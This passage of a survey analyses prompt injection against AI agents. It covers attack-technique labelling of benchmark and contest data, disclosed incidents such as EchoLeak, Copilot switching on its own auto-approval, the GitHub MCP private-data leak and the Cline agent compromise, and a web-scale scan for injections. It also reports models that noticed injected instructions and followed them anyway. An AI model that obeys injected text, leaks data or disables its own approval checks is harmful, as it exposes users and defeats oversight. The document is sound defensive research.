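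PICorpus is less varied than its size suggests. About 94% of it comes from LLMail-Inject, the 2024 contest SaTML CTF, and two games by the company Lakera in which players try to extract a secret from a model. AgentDojo supplies only 46 instructions. The collection is mainly a record of what people have tried, since most of the competition entries failed and some were not attacks at all. Of the entries from LLMail-Inject and SaTML CTF, the contests with published results, 2.2% achieved their goal.

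Damianakis and Psounis then labelled 8,663 templates, which are attack texts with a placeholder for the specific request. They used all 4,663 templates from thirteen benchmarks, which they call curated, and a random sample of 4,000 from the first phase of LLMail-Inject.

For each template, the researchers gave the labelling model, Claude Opus 5.5, definitions and examples of the 34 techniques in PIAtlas and had it list every technique present and quote the words that showed it. Over 99.5% of the quotations matched the template exactly. When the model labelled 64 templates twice, it gave identical sets of techniques for 83% of them.

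Damianakis labelled 300 of the templates without seeing the model's labels or knowing which dataset each template came from. The two sets of labels can be compared with an F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the model's labels that the human also gave, and $R$ is the share of the human's labels that the model found. The score was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. This is much higher than the 56% rate of exact agreement on techniques, because a single difference is enough to spoil an exact match.

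The model assigned two of the six classes somewhat too often. It assigned obfuscation to 110 of the 300 templates and social engineering to 142, while Damianakis assigned them to 100 and 131. Correcting for this lowers the share of LLMail-Inject templates with obfuscation from 69% to 63%, and the share with social engineering from 67% to 59%. These errors are too small to change the main findings.

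### What benchmarks leave out

The median curated template combines two classes and three techniques, and 77% of curated templates use only one or two classes. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attacks tend to combine several techniques from a few mechanisms. However, nearly every template counts as instruction manipulation, a class that annotators assign even to a bare command. A template with two classes is therefore usually a command plus one kind of persuasion or disguise.

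Agent Security Bench has a large effect on these figures because it supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 curated templates, and none of them uses more than two classes. Its templates come from putting 400 requests into each of five fixed wrappers. Without them, the share of curated templates with one or two classes falls to about 59%. In the LLMail-Inject sample, that share is 23%, so most of the sampled attacks from that competition combined three or more classes.

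The next table gives the share of each source's templates that belong to each class. It omits instruction manipulation, which is close to 100% for every source.

| Source | Templates | Structural spoofing | Obfuscation | Social engineering | Scenario framing | Output coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench | 2,000 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
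| AgentDojo | 36 | 94% | 8% | 89% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDyn | 11 | 82% | 9% | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| BrowseSafe | 1,079 | 33% | 5% | 82% | 51% | 5% |
| PIArena | 495 | 42% | 15% | 40% | 4% | 57% |
| CyberSecEval 2 and 3 | 154 | 13% | 18% | 27% | 26% | 14% |

Damianakis and Psounis count a class as covered if at least 5% of a benchmark's templates use it. By this rule, the first four benchmarks in the table, which researchers often use to test agent defences, cover two to four of the six classes. The rule is generous to AgentDojo and AgentDyn, which cover obfuscation with only three templates and one template, respectively. Among the benchmarks made of real injections, only CyberSecEval and a set of 20 templates from Greshake and colleagues cover all six.

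A missing class of attack matters only if such attacks work, which the corpus can't show. The Gray Swan competition provides some evidence that scenario framing works, since telling agents that they were in a simulation succeeded in half of its scenarios. None of the four agent benchmarks has a template of this kind, so a defence could do well on all four without facing such an attack.

### Why the clusters match only moderately

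In the clustering test described earlier, the groups agreed with the labels at 0.51, about halfway between chance and a perfect match. The same encoder scored 0.36 without the instruction to represent rhetorical strategy. But Agent Security Bench's repeated wrappers made the task easier, and excluding that benchmark lowered the instructed encoder's score to 0.37, only slightly above the 0.32 from grouping the templates by source.

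The main obstacle was each benchmark's own style. Within a benchmark, two templates with the same techniques fell in the same group 48% of the time, compared with 9% for templates with different techniques. Across benchmarks, templates with the same techniques fell in the same group only 0.2% of the time, compared with 5% for random pairs. Although the encoder was trained to represent meaning, it still responded to topic, vocabulary and grammar.

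The scoring also made a perfect match impossible, because it compared 33 groups with 631 combinations of labels. Damianakis and Psounis rule out the labels as a cause because repeated runs of the labelling model nearly always agreed, but this shows only that the labels are consistent, not that they are correct. The test treats two templates as different if their labels differ by even one technique, and the model and Damianakis often disagreed about a template's full set of techniques. Labelling errors therefore probably lowered the score too.

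### Curated and competition attacks

The LLMail-Inject sample differs greatly from the curated templates. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attackers who face a live defence favour kinds of attack that benchmarks underrepresent. The middle column below excludes Agent Security Bench.

| Class | Curated | Curated, without Agent Security Bench | LLMail-Inject sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural spoofing (imitated source) | 35% | 32% | 76% |
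| Obfuscation | 5% | 9% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 52% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 24% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 15% | 12% |

Excluding that one benchmark barely changes the differences in structural spoofing and obfuscation, but it shrinks the difference in social engineering from 37 points to 15. The conclusion about social engineering is therefore much weaker than it appeared in the original comparison.

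All the competition figures come from one contest with one kind of task. An email assistant may encourage social engineering simply because people write emails to persuade one another. The comparison pools all the levels, models and defences, so it can't show whether participants changed their methods to suit a particular defence. The researchers' sampling method over-represented emails that triggered the sending tool, but most attacks in the sample still failed, so the percentages reflect what participants tried more than what worked.

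The strategy labels from the Gray Swan competition provide a rough second test, though their definitions differ. Imitating a trusted source was common there too. About 30% of attempts posed as a system prompt, and 21% included invented conversation turns. About half gave the model some justification for the harmful action, a form of social engineering. But only 9% encoded or hid their text, compared with 69% that used obfuscation in LLMail-Inject. PIAtlas defines obfuscation more broadly, which explains some of the gap. The rest probably comes from the defences, since participants in LLMail-Inject had to get past detectors and the Gray Swan competition had none. If so, the share of obfuscated attacks a team should expect depends on whether its system filters what the agent reads.

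## Disclosed incidents and measurements of deployed systems

Benchmarks and competitions use targets set up to be attacked. Evidence about products in everyday use comes mostly from reports of single incidents and from scans of the public web for injected text. Incident reports can show in detail how an attack worked, but not how often such attacks happen. Researchers can count the injected texts found in a scan, but they usually can't tell whether an agent obeyed any of them.

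### Four cases

In each of these cases, the injected text was dangerous only because the agent had a permission meant for ordinary work.

| Product | Entry point | Permission | Consequence | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email | Access to work data, and a way to load images from outside | An outsider could take the data | Microsoft patched it in May 2025 |
| GitHub Copilot | A comment in source code | Freedom to change its own settings | An outsider could run commands on a developer's computer | Microsoft patched it in August 2025 |
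| An agent using GitHub's MCP server | A public issue | Access to both public and private projects | Private information could end up in a public project | Narrower permissions for the agent |
| Cline's issue-sorting agent | The title of a public issue | Use of a command line, in a process anyone could start | Someone published an unauthorised version of Cline | Cline replaced the version and revoked the stolen token |

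The first case, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), let an outsider steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one crafted email, as Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak*. The recipient didn't have to click anything, because Copilot retrieved the email automatically. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the email never mentioned AI and read like a message to a person, so Microsoft's injection classifier missed it. Copilot's reply included an image, and the request to load that image carried the data out.

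Researchers at the security company Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reported Microsoft's statement that no attackers had accessed users' data. EchoLeak is therefore a proven vulnerability with no known data theft. Willison (2025) had already seen the same pattern in a dozen products, and calls its three elements the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out.

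The security researcher Johann Rehberger exploited a flaw in GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773) by putting a plain instruction in a source-code comment. The instruction made the agent turn on a setting that approved its actions automatically, so it could then run commands without asking the user. Requiring approval for each command gives little protection if the agent can turn that requirement off. The attack did not need private data.

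A similar setting made a flaw in Claude for Chrome more serious. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that another browser extension could fake a user's click and make the assistant read Gmail, Google Docs and the calendar. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated it high severity, or critical if the user had let the assistant act without asking. Constantin groups this with other attacks on agents, but the faked click involved no injected text, so a model trained to resist injection would have been just as exposed.

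Invariant Labs published the GitHub MCP case in May 2025. An outsider posted an issue (a public report of a problem) in someone's public project. When the owner asked an agent to look through the issues, text injected in the outsider's issue led the agent to read the owner's private projects and publish what it found. The MCP server worked as designed, so it had no bug to patch. Invariant Labs recommended restricting what the agent could reach, for example to one project per session.

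The developers of Cline, a coding assistant, used an agent built on Claude Code to sort reported issues. Willison (2026) explains that this agent ran whenever anyone opened an issue, read the title as part of its prompt, and could run commands. The researcher Adnan Khan published details on 9 February 2026 after getting no response from Cline. Eight days later, someone released an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to an issue with an injection in its title. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, the attacker also poisoned a cache in Cline's automated workflows to obtain publishing credentials.

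The unauthorised version installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' computers. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says that the company released a corrected version within eight hours, and that no malicious code was "delivered" because OpenClaw is a legitimate project. This seems to understate the risk, since an agent that users did not choose gives attackers another way into their computers. But *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) probably overstates the damage, because the 4,000 in its title is an approximate number of downloads, and one developer or automated build system can download a package many times.

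### Demonstrations and attacks

Only the Cline case is known to have gone beyond a demonstration, and the attacker's motive is unclear because installing a legitimate program brought no obvious profit. Researchers found the other three flaws and reported them so that others could fix them.

Larger collections also consist mostly of demonstrations. Damianakis and Psounis analyse thirteen incidents, all disclosed by researchers or security companies. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, analyse 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026, most of them also research. They count the Freysa case of November 2024 as the first real financial loss, but the $47,000 in cryptocurrency was a prize won in a public game where players paid to try to persuade an AI agent to release it.

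*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for injecting instructions into AI agents. This is evidence that they intend to attack agents, but not that any attack has succeeded.

Criminal cases may not be rare even though few are known. Criminals benefit from hiding attacks that researchers would publish, and a victim may never connect a leak to an email that an assistant read months before. Researchers also prefer to attack well-known products with many connections because these attacks attract more attention, a bias that Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge in their set. Selection can also leave out important cases, such as the GitHub MCP case, which neither collection includes.

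### Plain wording and unusual delivery

Damianakis and Psounis sorted the text of their thirteen incidents into the six PIAtlas classes and found that no incident fell into more than three. Every incident used instruction manipulation, and five used structural spoofing, which imitates a trusted source. Social engineering, scenario framing and output coercion each appeared in two incidents, and obfuscation appeared in one. Counting documented variants of the attacks adds one case each of structural spoofing and obfuscation.

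The wording was often even simpler than this suggests, because instruction manipulation includes bare commands. Four of the thirteen incidents used only instruction manipulation in their main form. One was an attack on ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in which a web page contained text addressed to ChatGPT with instructions on where to navigate. The text was fully visible to human visitors.

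Many of the incidents depended mainly on how the attacker's text reached the AI system. An attack on the Comet browser hid a plain instruction behind a spoiler tag on Reddit, which conceals text until a reader clicks on it. The RoguePilot attack placed its text in an invisible comment in a GitHub issue, and Copilot received it when a user opened a coding workspace from that issue. Slack's AI assistant retrieved an attacker's message from a public channel while answering someone else's question.

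Most of the sampled attacks from the LLMail-Inject competition combined three or more classes, but only three of the thirteen incidents did. One likely reason is that participants had to email an assistant whose defences they knew, so they could change little except the wording. A researcher studying a real product can look for an unguarded route instead, and may then need only a simple instruction. With so few incidents, this comparison is suggestive at best.

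### The promptware kill chain

Kill chains divide an attack into stages so defenders can look for places to interrupt it. Brodt and colleagues propose a seven-stage kill chain for promptware, their term for malware that works through prompts. The last column shows how many of their 36 cases reached each stage, according to their table of cases.

| Stage | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Injected text enters the model's context | 36 |
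| Privilege escalation | The text gets past a rule or safeguard | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model examine what it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The text remains available for later use | 17 |
| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or applications | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | 36 |

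An attack need not pass through every stage. In this set, three cases had two stages, 11 had three, 13 had four and nine had five, the maximum. Thus 22 cases had at least four stages, although the paper's abstract gives "at least twenty-one" and its introduction "at least fifteen".

Brodt and colleagues see a clear trend toward attacks with more stages. None of the three cases from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. Attacks probably have become more elaborate, because agents gained memory, tools and connections to other services. But the researchers chose prominent cases, and by 2025 a simple attack on a chatbot was no longer remarkable enough to attract attention, so the trend may partly reflect what people thought was worth publishing.

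The definitions are also loose enough to affect the counts. Brodt and colleagues equate privilege escalation with jailbreaking, but their entry for EchoLeak at this stage is Copilot automatically mixing the email with other data, which few people would call a jailbreak. Nine of the 17 cases of persistence are weak ones, in which a hostile email or document stays where the agent might retrieve it again. If those nine did not count as persistence, the number of cases with four or more stages would fall from 22 to 17.

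Brodt and colleagues accept that attackers can skip or merge stages, and offer the scheme as a tool for thinking rather than a strict classification. They argue that earlier surveys concentrated on the first two stages, injection and jailbreaking. The scheme is quite useful for thinking about later stages, where a team that expects some injections to get through can still make the agent ask before it writes to long-term memory, or check whether an outgoing email repeats text from an incoming one.

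### Whether the comparison with malware holds

Brodt and colleagues object to treating prompt injection as a version of SQL injection. Although the two have the same cause, SQL injection mainly endangers a database, while prompt injection can endanger anything the application can reach, which could include files or a home's lights and heating.

Some of their cases behave like familiar kinds of malware. Morris II, a worm demonstrated in March 2024, made an email assistant copy the injected text into outgoing emails, so the recipients' assistants received it too. AgentHopper spread between coding assistants through shared code. ZombAI saved an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to keep checking a web page for new commands, which gave the attacker continuing control.

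Unlike a malicious program, which usually does the same thing each time it runs, injected text has to get the model to comply again on every run, and Brodt and colleagues note that the outcome is not deterministic. The text also does nothing by itself, and its effect depends on the permissions and features of the application that reads it. A company that runs the application on its own servers can remove the vulnerable feature for every user at once.

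The comparison is weakest for remote control. Only ZombAI and Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft Copilot, controlled an agent through a continuing supply of prompts. In other cases, such as attacks on Claude Computer Use and the coding agent Devin, the injection only got a program running, and conventional malware then took over. In the Cline attack, the injection was likewise only the first step, and the attacker did the damage with a stolen publishing token.

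Prompt injection can deliver malware and can sometimes behave like it. The seven stages are a reasonable guide to what defenders should prepare for. But the evidence doesn't yet support using the term "promptware" to describe current crime, because the worms in the collection spread only in researchers' demonstrations.

### Searching 1.2 billion web addresses

The largest measurement of injections on the public web is *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026). It covers about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, with 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

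Running a language model on so many pages would have cost too much, so the researchers searched for phrases instead. They collected typical injection phrases from research papers and reports, then swapped in alternative verbs and nouns to make a list of 3,963 phrases. The search found 27,860 matches, many of them on harmless pages such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers grouped similar matches, inspected examples and removed the harmless ones, which left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts.

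Another 3,312 came from Censys and Shodan, which scan internet-connected computers. Because those searches looked only for suspected injections, they can't show how common injections are, but they do give a broader picture of what people write. Most of the study's later figures use the combined set of 15,387.

Prompt injection on web pages appears to be rare, judging by the figures from Khodayari and colleagues, although they call it widespread. They recognised injections on about one page in 124,000 and about one host in 87,000. The injections are also highly repetitive. Only 54 templates account for 95% of the combined set, and one of them appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. The number of hosts therefore gives a better idea of how many people are doing this than the number of injections does.

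The reviewers accepted every match in an HTTP header, which is technical information that a server sends along with a page, because such phrases have no ordinary use there. This reasoning is plausible, but it calls for some caution because about half of the combined set did not go through the same inspection as the rest.

### Who writes them, and why

Most of these injections are not attacks on a website's visitors. Site operators themselves wrote 80.6% of those in Common Crawl. Another 17.6% came from people who supply content to a site, such as employers posting job advertisements, and 1.8% came from users' comments and similar contributions.

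Khodayari and colleagues inferred the purpose of each injection from its text. One injection can have several purposes, so the counts for each purpose add up to more than 15,387.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts | Typical aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Make the model produce nonsense |
| Data protection | 4,093 | 1,795 | Stop reuse of personal or copyrighted material |
| Bot identification | 3,096 | 245 | Make an AI visitor reveal itself |
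| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Replace the model's task with another |
| Reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Promote a product, source or person |
| Data theft | 13 | 10 | Obtain hidden instructions or secrets |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, and data protection and bot identification as defensive. The boundary is doubtful, because a site owner may use nonsense to keep programs from copying the site. They describe the main conflict as between people who publish content and people who collect it automatically. If many of the disruptive texts are defences against copying, their table greatly overstates the share of hostile injections.

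The attacks that most worry security researchers were rare. Only 13 injections tried to obtain hidden information, and another 157, counted under disruption, tried to get a model to run a destructive command or database query. Injections promoting a job candidate were also rare, at 48.

A December 2026 case shows that companies also use defensive injections outside web pages. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool returned error messages containing instructions for AI agents to provide the user's login name and email address, and the agent's model, task and current instructions. The developer's requests required none of this information.

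Alibaba Cloud said that this was a measure against suspected automated abuse and that a high rate of requests had triggered it. It promised to stop sending such messages as prompts. Its explanation is incomplete, because the developer who reported the problem could get the same response with a single request. That developer sent no data, and there is no evidence that anyone else's agent did. Another user couldn't reproduce the behaviour.

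This case is unusual because the message almost certainly came from Alibaba Cloud itself and not from an intruder. The developer checked the connection and found a valid certificate for the company. A rule to trust replies from well-known services would have failed here. The case is also hard to classify as the work of either researchers or criminals, since a legitimate company sent the injection to its own customers.

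### What a scan can recognise

About 70% of the prompt injections in the combined set were in places that browsers never display, such as headers, comments in a page's code, and data intended for search engines. Others were in the visible part of the page, but the text was tiny, faint or covered. Khodayari and colleagues loaded the pages in January 2026 and found only 236 injections that a visitor could see.

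Much of this hidden text may be harmless, since a site owner addressing machines has no reason to show the message to people, and a header is a natural place for it. Hiding text is therefore weak evidence of bad intent. Text hidden in headers also matters less than it seems to, because many agents never receive a page's headers.

The scan can't find injections that avoid the phrases on its list, so it would mostly miss those that are in other languages, encoded, or worded as polite requests. It would probably not have caught EchoLeak's email, which read like an ordinary message to a person. A malicious site can also show the injected text only to AI agents and send Common Crawl a clean page. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, has reported obfuscated injections and others that load dynamically.

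The search method also affects the findings about technique. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections try to replace the model's task directly, and conclude that injections on the web are more varied in purpose than in form. But many of the phrases they searched for are commands to ignore earlier instructions. A search for those commands will find texts that contain them, so the 99% figure is weak evidence about injections in general.

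Public registries of agent skills would be even harder to scan. A skill consists of instructions to a model, so a phrase that looks suspicious on a web page may be normal in a skill. A scan of an MCP server registry would also miss rug pulls, in which a server changes its tools after the scan.

### Whether the injections work

An injection on a page only has an effect if an agent reads and obeys it. To see how often that might happen, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different injections and the pages that contained them. They asked 13 models, 11 of them open, to summarise each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. They counted an injection as successful when the model followed it instead of summarising the page.

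| Format the model received | Injection succeeded | Model failed to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page in a browser | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Of the 5,200 runs, 81 succeeded, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8.0%, for small models reading plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden, leaving it looking like an ordinary sentence. The rates for HTML and full responses were low partly because long pages often exceeded a model's limit, so it produced no usable answer.

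In six runs, the model pointed out the malicious instruction but followed it anyway. One of these models warned about the page and still gave the output specified in the injection.

These rates are much lower than those from most benchmarks, which is unsurprising because many of the texts are crude and nobody had tuned them against the tested models. The models only had to write a summary and had no tools, so the experiment can't show how much damage an agent might do. The sample also includes each distinct injection only once, however many pages carry it, so 1.6% is not the chance that a randomly chosen injection on the web will work.

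### Changes over time

Many of the injections had been online for months. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from three months earlier, 93% already contained an injection. The share was 77% at six months and 66% at twelve.

The study's conclusion that injections last a long time is based on pages that still had one in October 2025, which excludes every page whose owner had already removed it. In January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements were missing. Some job advertisements had expired and some forms had changed, while a few sites may have served different content to the automated browser. Injections in headers might last longer, since an operator can set one once and forget about it.

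In a more recent search of Common Crawl, Google measured a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Khodayari and colleagues. Two points in time can't establish a trend, though the number would roughly triple in a year if that rate continued. Google did not estimate what share of the web the malicious injections made up, and if they were very rare to begin with, they would still be rare after a 32% increase. The measurement also doesn't show whether more of them were succeeding.

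## What the catalogues have in common

Damianakis and Psounis compared the existing catalogues by building a crosswalk, a table that maps their categories to those of the authors' own catalogue, PIAtlas. They read every taxonomy, standard and set of labels for prompt injection and jailbreaks that they could find from 2022 to September 2026, and copied 1,488 categories word for word from 44 of them. Of these categories, 779 fit at least one of the six PIAtlas classes, which describe how an attacker builds injected text. The other 709 describe something else, such as the attacker's goal or the route the text took.

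The split depends on which catalogues are included. Damianakis and Psounis left out lists that don't classify attack text, including OWASP's list for agents. Neither MCP-38 nor the survey by Ferrag and colleagues is among the 44. Most of the threats in MCP-38 don't depend on wording, so adding lists like it would raise the share of categories unrelated to construction.

Catalogues that do describe how attacks are constructed often use the same word for different things. HackAPrompt uses "virtualization" to mean giving the model a persona, while a 2024 scheme by Kang and colleagues uses it to mean putting the request inside a story. Even "injection" varies in meaning, and one scheme for multi-message jailbreaks uses it for, among other things, dictating phrases that the reply must contain.

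Many categories also fit several classes. For example, the security company HiddenLayer has a category called "cognitive manipulation" that could belong to any PIAtlas class except structural spoofing, depending on the technique. The crosswalk therefore can't reliably translate old labels into new ones, and reclassifying an attack often requires its text.

Of the 29 schemes that Damianakis and Psounis describe in detail, only eight have a category for structural spoofing, in which injected text imitates a trusted source. A tester who used one of the other 21 as a checklist could easily leave out this technique, which was very common in the LLMail-Inject competition.

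### Seven ways to sort an attack

Apart from construction, the catalogues classify attacks along a few axes. The table lists the main ones, each with a catalogue that uses it and the label that the hostile email from the first section would get. The instruction hierarchy is OpenAI's 2024 proposal for training models to rank messages by the privilege of their source.

| Axis | Question | Example of a catalogue | The hostile email |
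|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | How did the text reach the model? | Maloyan and Namiot, first dimension | Indirect |
| Construction | How did the attacker build the text? | PIAtlas | Depends on the wording |
| Goal | What does the attacker want? | Perez and Ribeiro | Goal hijacking |
| Search method | How did the attacker find the text? | Wang and colleagues | Manual template, if a person wrote it |
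| Stage | How far has the attack got? | Brodt and colleagues | Initial access, then actions on objective |
| Trust | How much authority does the source have? | Instruction hierarchy | Tool output, the lowest rank |
| Target | What kind of system does it affect? | Khodayari and colleagues | An agent that carries out tasks |

Damianakis and Psounis found two more axes, mainly in work on jailbreaks. One is the weakness in safety training that lets an attack succeed, and the other is how much access to the model's internals the attacker needs.

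MCP-38 and the OWASP lists are organized somewhat differently, because they describe the defender's work as well as the attack. MCP-38 groups threats by remedy, and OWASP ranks risks by priority. A better remedy, for example, could change either arrangement even if the attacks stayed the same.

Most catalogues classify attacks on more than one axis. This causes little trouble when each attack gets a separate label on each axis, as in the scheme by Maloyan and Namiot, but more when a single list mixes categories from different axes, as in the four domains of Ferrag and colleagues.

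### One attack in five catalogues

In the GitHub MCP case, text in a public issue led an agent to copy information from its user's private projects into a public one. The table applies five catalogues to the case.

| Catalogue | Label for the case | What the label describes |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrag and colleagues | Input manipulation or protocol vulnerability | The broad kind of threat |
| Maloyan and Namiot | Indirect, through a poisoned issue; text-based; single-shot | The route, the form and the spread |
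| MCP-38 | Indirect prompt injection, parasitic toolchain and data exfiltration | The threats that need a remedy |
| OWASP list for agents | Goal hijack, tool misuse and privilege abuse | What went wrong in the agent |
| PIAtlas | Instruction manipulation, plus any class that the wording adds | How the attacker built the text |

These labels don't contradict one another, since each depends on a different feature of the attack. Putting the same text in a project's documentation would change the delivery label from Maloyan and Namiot but not the PIAtlas label. Disguising the text as a system message would add the PIAtlas label for structural spoofing but leave the OWASP labels unchanged. If the text had asked the agent to delete the private projects instead of publishing data from them, data exfiltration would no longer apply, but the construction could be the same.

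Shen and colleagues argue that no single entry in the earlier frameworks adequately describes this case. Their own MCP-38 doesn't cover it in a single entry either, since they cite it as evidence for three threats. That is reasonable for a list organised by remedy, because isolating what the agent reads might stop the injection, while monitoring the flow of data might stop the leak.

Some differences come from how the case is described rather than from the catalogues. Shen and colleagues write that the text was in a malicious file, but Maloyan and Namiot put it in an issue, as Invariant Labs did in its original report. Maloyan and Namiot illustrate the attack with text that poses as a system message, but attribute its success to language that made reading private files seem necessary for the task. PIAtlas would class the fake system message as structural spoofing and the persuasive language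 probably as social engineering. Anyone coding an incident therefore needs the original text, since a summary that is accurate enough for one axis may be misleading on another.

### Why totals of 30, 38 and 185 can't be compared

Ferrag and colleagues list over 30 techniques, MCP-38 has 38 threats, and CrowdStrike advertises more than 185 named techniques. These totals aren't comparable because the lists cover different things. Ferrag and colleagues include backdoors planted during training, and MCP-38 includes stolen access tokens, but PIAtlas would include neither.

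Totals also depend on the level of detail. PIAtlas has three levels, so its total could be 6, 34 or 131.

A catalogue with several dimensions raises a further problem. Maloyan and Namiot have 18 entries for delivery, 9 for modality and 7 for propagation, if attacks that happen only once count as a kind of propagation. Adding these gives 34 entries. But an attack takes one label from each dimension, so the scheme can describe

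$$18 \times 9 \times 7 = 1{,}134$$

combinations. Many of them would never occur, and some attacks need two labels from the same dimension, so 1,134 isn't a count of attacks either.

The crosswalk's count of 1,488 categories has the same limitation. Many schemes have an entry for giving the model a persona, and the count includes each one separately.

A long list can also be less complete than a short one. A catalogue with 185 ways to word an injection might omit attacks in which a server changes a tool after the user has approved it. A team can judge a list's coverage better by checking which axes it includes, and then how finely it divides the axis the team cares about, than by counting its entries.

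### Three accounts of a shared structure

Most of the attacks that mislead an agent follow the same sequence:

1. Text from an untrusted source gains authority over the agent.
2. That authority meets a permission the agent already has.
3. The result leaves the system or persists in it.

In the GitHub MCP case, the agent treated a stranger's issue as a user's request, had access to private projects, and leaked information from them through a public one. In the attack on GitHub Copilot, the agent treated a code comment as an instruction, had permission to edit its own settings, and made a change that persisted.

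Different catalogues can describe the same attack because they focus on different steps in the sequence. Catalogues of delivery and construction cover the first step in detail. OWASP's entry on excessive agency and the access-control threats in MCP-38 concern the second step. Goals and propagation belong to the third.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and outside communication is narrower than the three-step sequence because it covers only data theft. But it is easier to check, since a developer can look for the three conditions before any attack happens.

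Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* that attacks on agents arise from a mismatch between trust and authorisation. They say a system usually grants an agent's permissions once, while the agent's trustworthiness changes with everything it reads. An agent that has just read a hostile web page, for example, keeps the permissions it had before.

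They divide an agent's work into three stages. In belief formation, the agent builds a picture of the situation from what it reads. In intent generation, it makes a plan. At the permission stage, the system decides whether to allow the planned action. They propose allowing an action only if

$$\frac{T_B \times T_I}{R_P} \ge \theta,$$

where $T_B$ is trust in the agent's beliefs, $T_I$ is trust in its plan, $R_P$ is the risk of the action and $\theta$ is a safety threshold. $T_B$ depends on where the information came from, how confident the model is, and whether repeated reasoning gives consistent results. $R_P$ is the highest of three scores, for how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how far its effects could spread. If the ratio falls between two thresholds, the system asks the user.

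Shi and colleagues apply this to an incident from December 2025 involving the Doubao AI Phone, which has a built-in agent. Users asked the agent to get tickets in flash sales, and it tapped the screen far faster than a person could. Services such as WeChat and Alipay reportedly took it for a malicious bot and froze the users' accounts. Shi and colleagues give the belief a trust score of 1.0, use 0.9 and 0.2 for two aspects of the plan, and set the risk at 0.9. The ratio is

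$$\frac{1.0 \times 0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9} = 0.2,$$

well below their threshold of 1.2, so their system would have blocked the action.

The example is weak support for the formula because Shi and colleagues chose the scores themselves after the event. Also, with a risk of 0.9, even a perfectly trusted agent would score only $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$ and miss the threshold. Requiring approval for any action that risky may be sensible, but then trust makes no difference to the decision. The general idea of the mismatch doesn't depend on this formula, though, and could be right even if nobody finds a good way to calculate trust.

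### Attacks that don't fit

The next table checks the three accounts against the GitHub MCP case and five harder cases.

| Case | Three-step sequence | Lethal trifecta | Mismatch of trust and authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP case | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| GitHub Copilot changes its own settings | Fits | Doesn't fit, since it needs no private data | Fits |
| A fake weather forecast changes a decision | Fits partly, since the text gives no order | Doesn't fit unless data leaves | Fits, as a false belief |
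| The Doubao agent taps too fast | Doesn't fit, since there is no untrusted text | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| A thief finds an access token in a log | Doesn't fit, since no model reads anything | Doesn't fit | Fits loosely |
| An intruder reads network messages | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |

Token theft partly fits the mismatch. The service accepts the token from whoever holds it, so the permission remains even when there is no longer a reason to trust the holder. But Shi and colleagues score an agent's beliefs and plans, so their model has nothing to measure when a thief uses a token without an agent.

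Interception fits none of the accounts if the intruder only reads the messages, because the attack doesn't require a model to make a mistake or anyone to misuse an agent's permission. If the intruder also changes a tool's description on its way to the host, the model reads hostile text and the attack becomes an ordinary indirect injection. A catalogue entry called "interception" may therefore cover two attacks with different structures.

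The mismatch fits the most cases, partly because it is the weakest claim. In hindsight, almost any harmful action by an agent involved a permission the agent shouldn't have had at that moment. The lethal trifecta fits the fewest cases but gives the most useful prediction, which is that removing any one of the three conditions will prevent data theft by injection. It is hard to know whether a condition is really gone. In EchoLeak, the data left through a request to load an image, which few people would think of as communication.

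Meta's "Rule of Two", which Maloyan and Namiot recommend, is meant to extend the trifecta to cover destructive actions as well as data theft. An agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can access sensitive data, and it can change things or communicate externally. However, the rule permits an agent without access to sensitive data to both read untrusted input and delete files, so an injection could still do damage.

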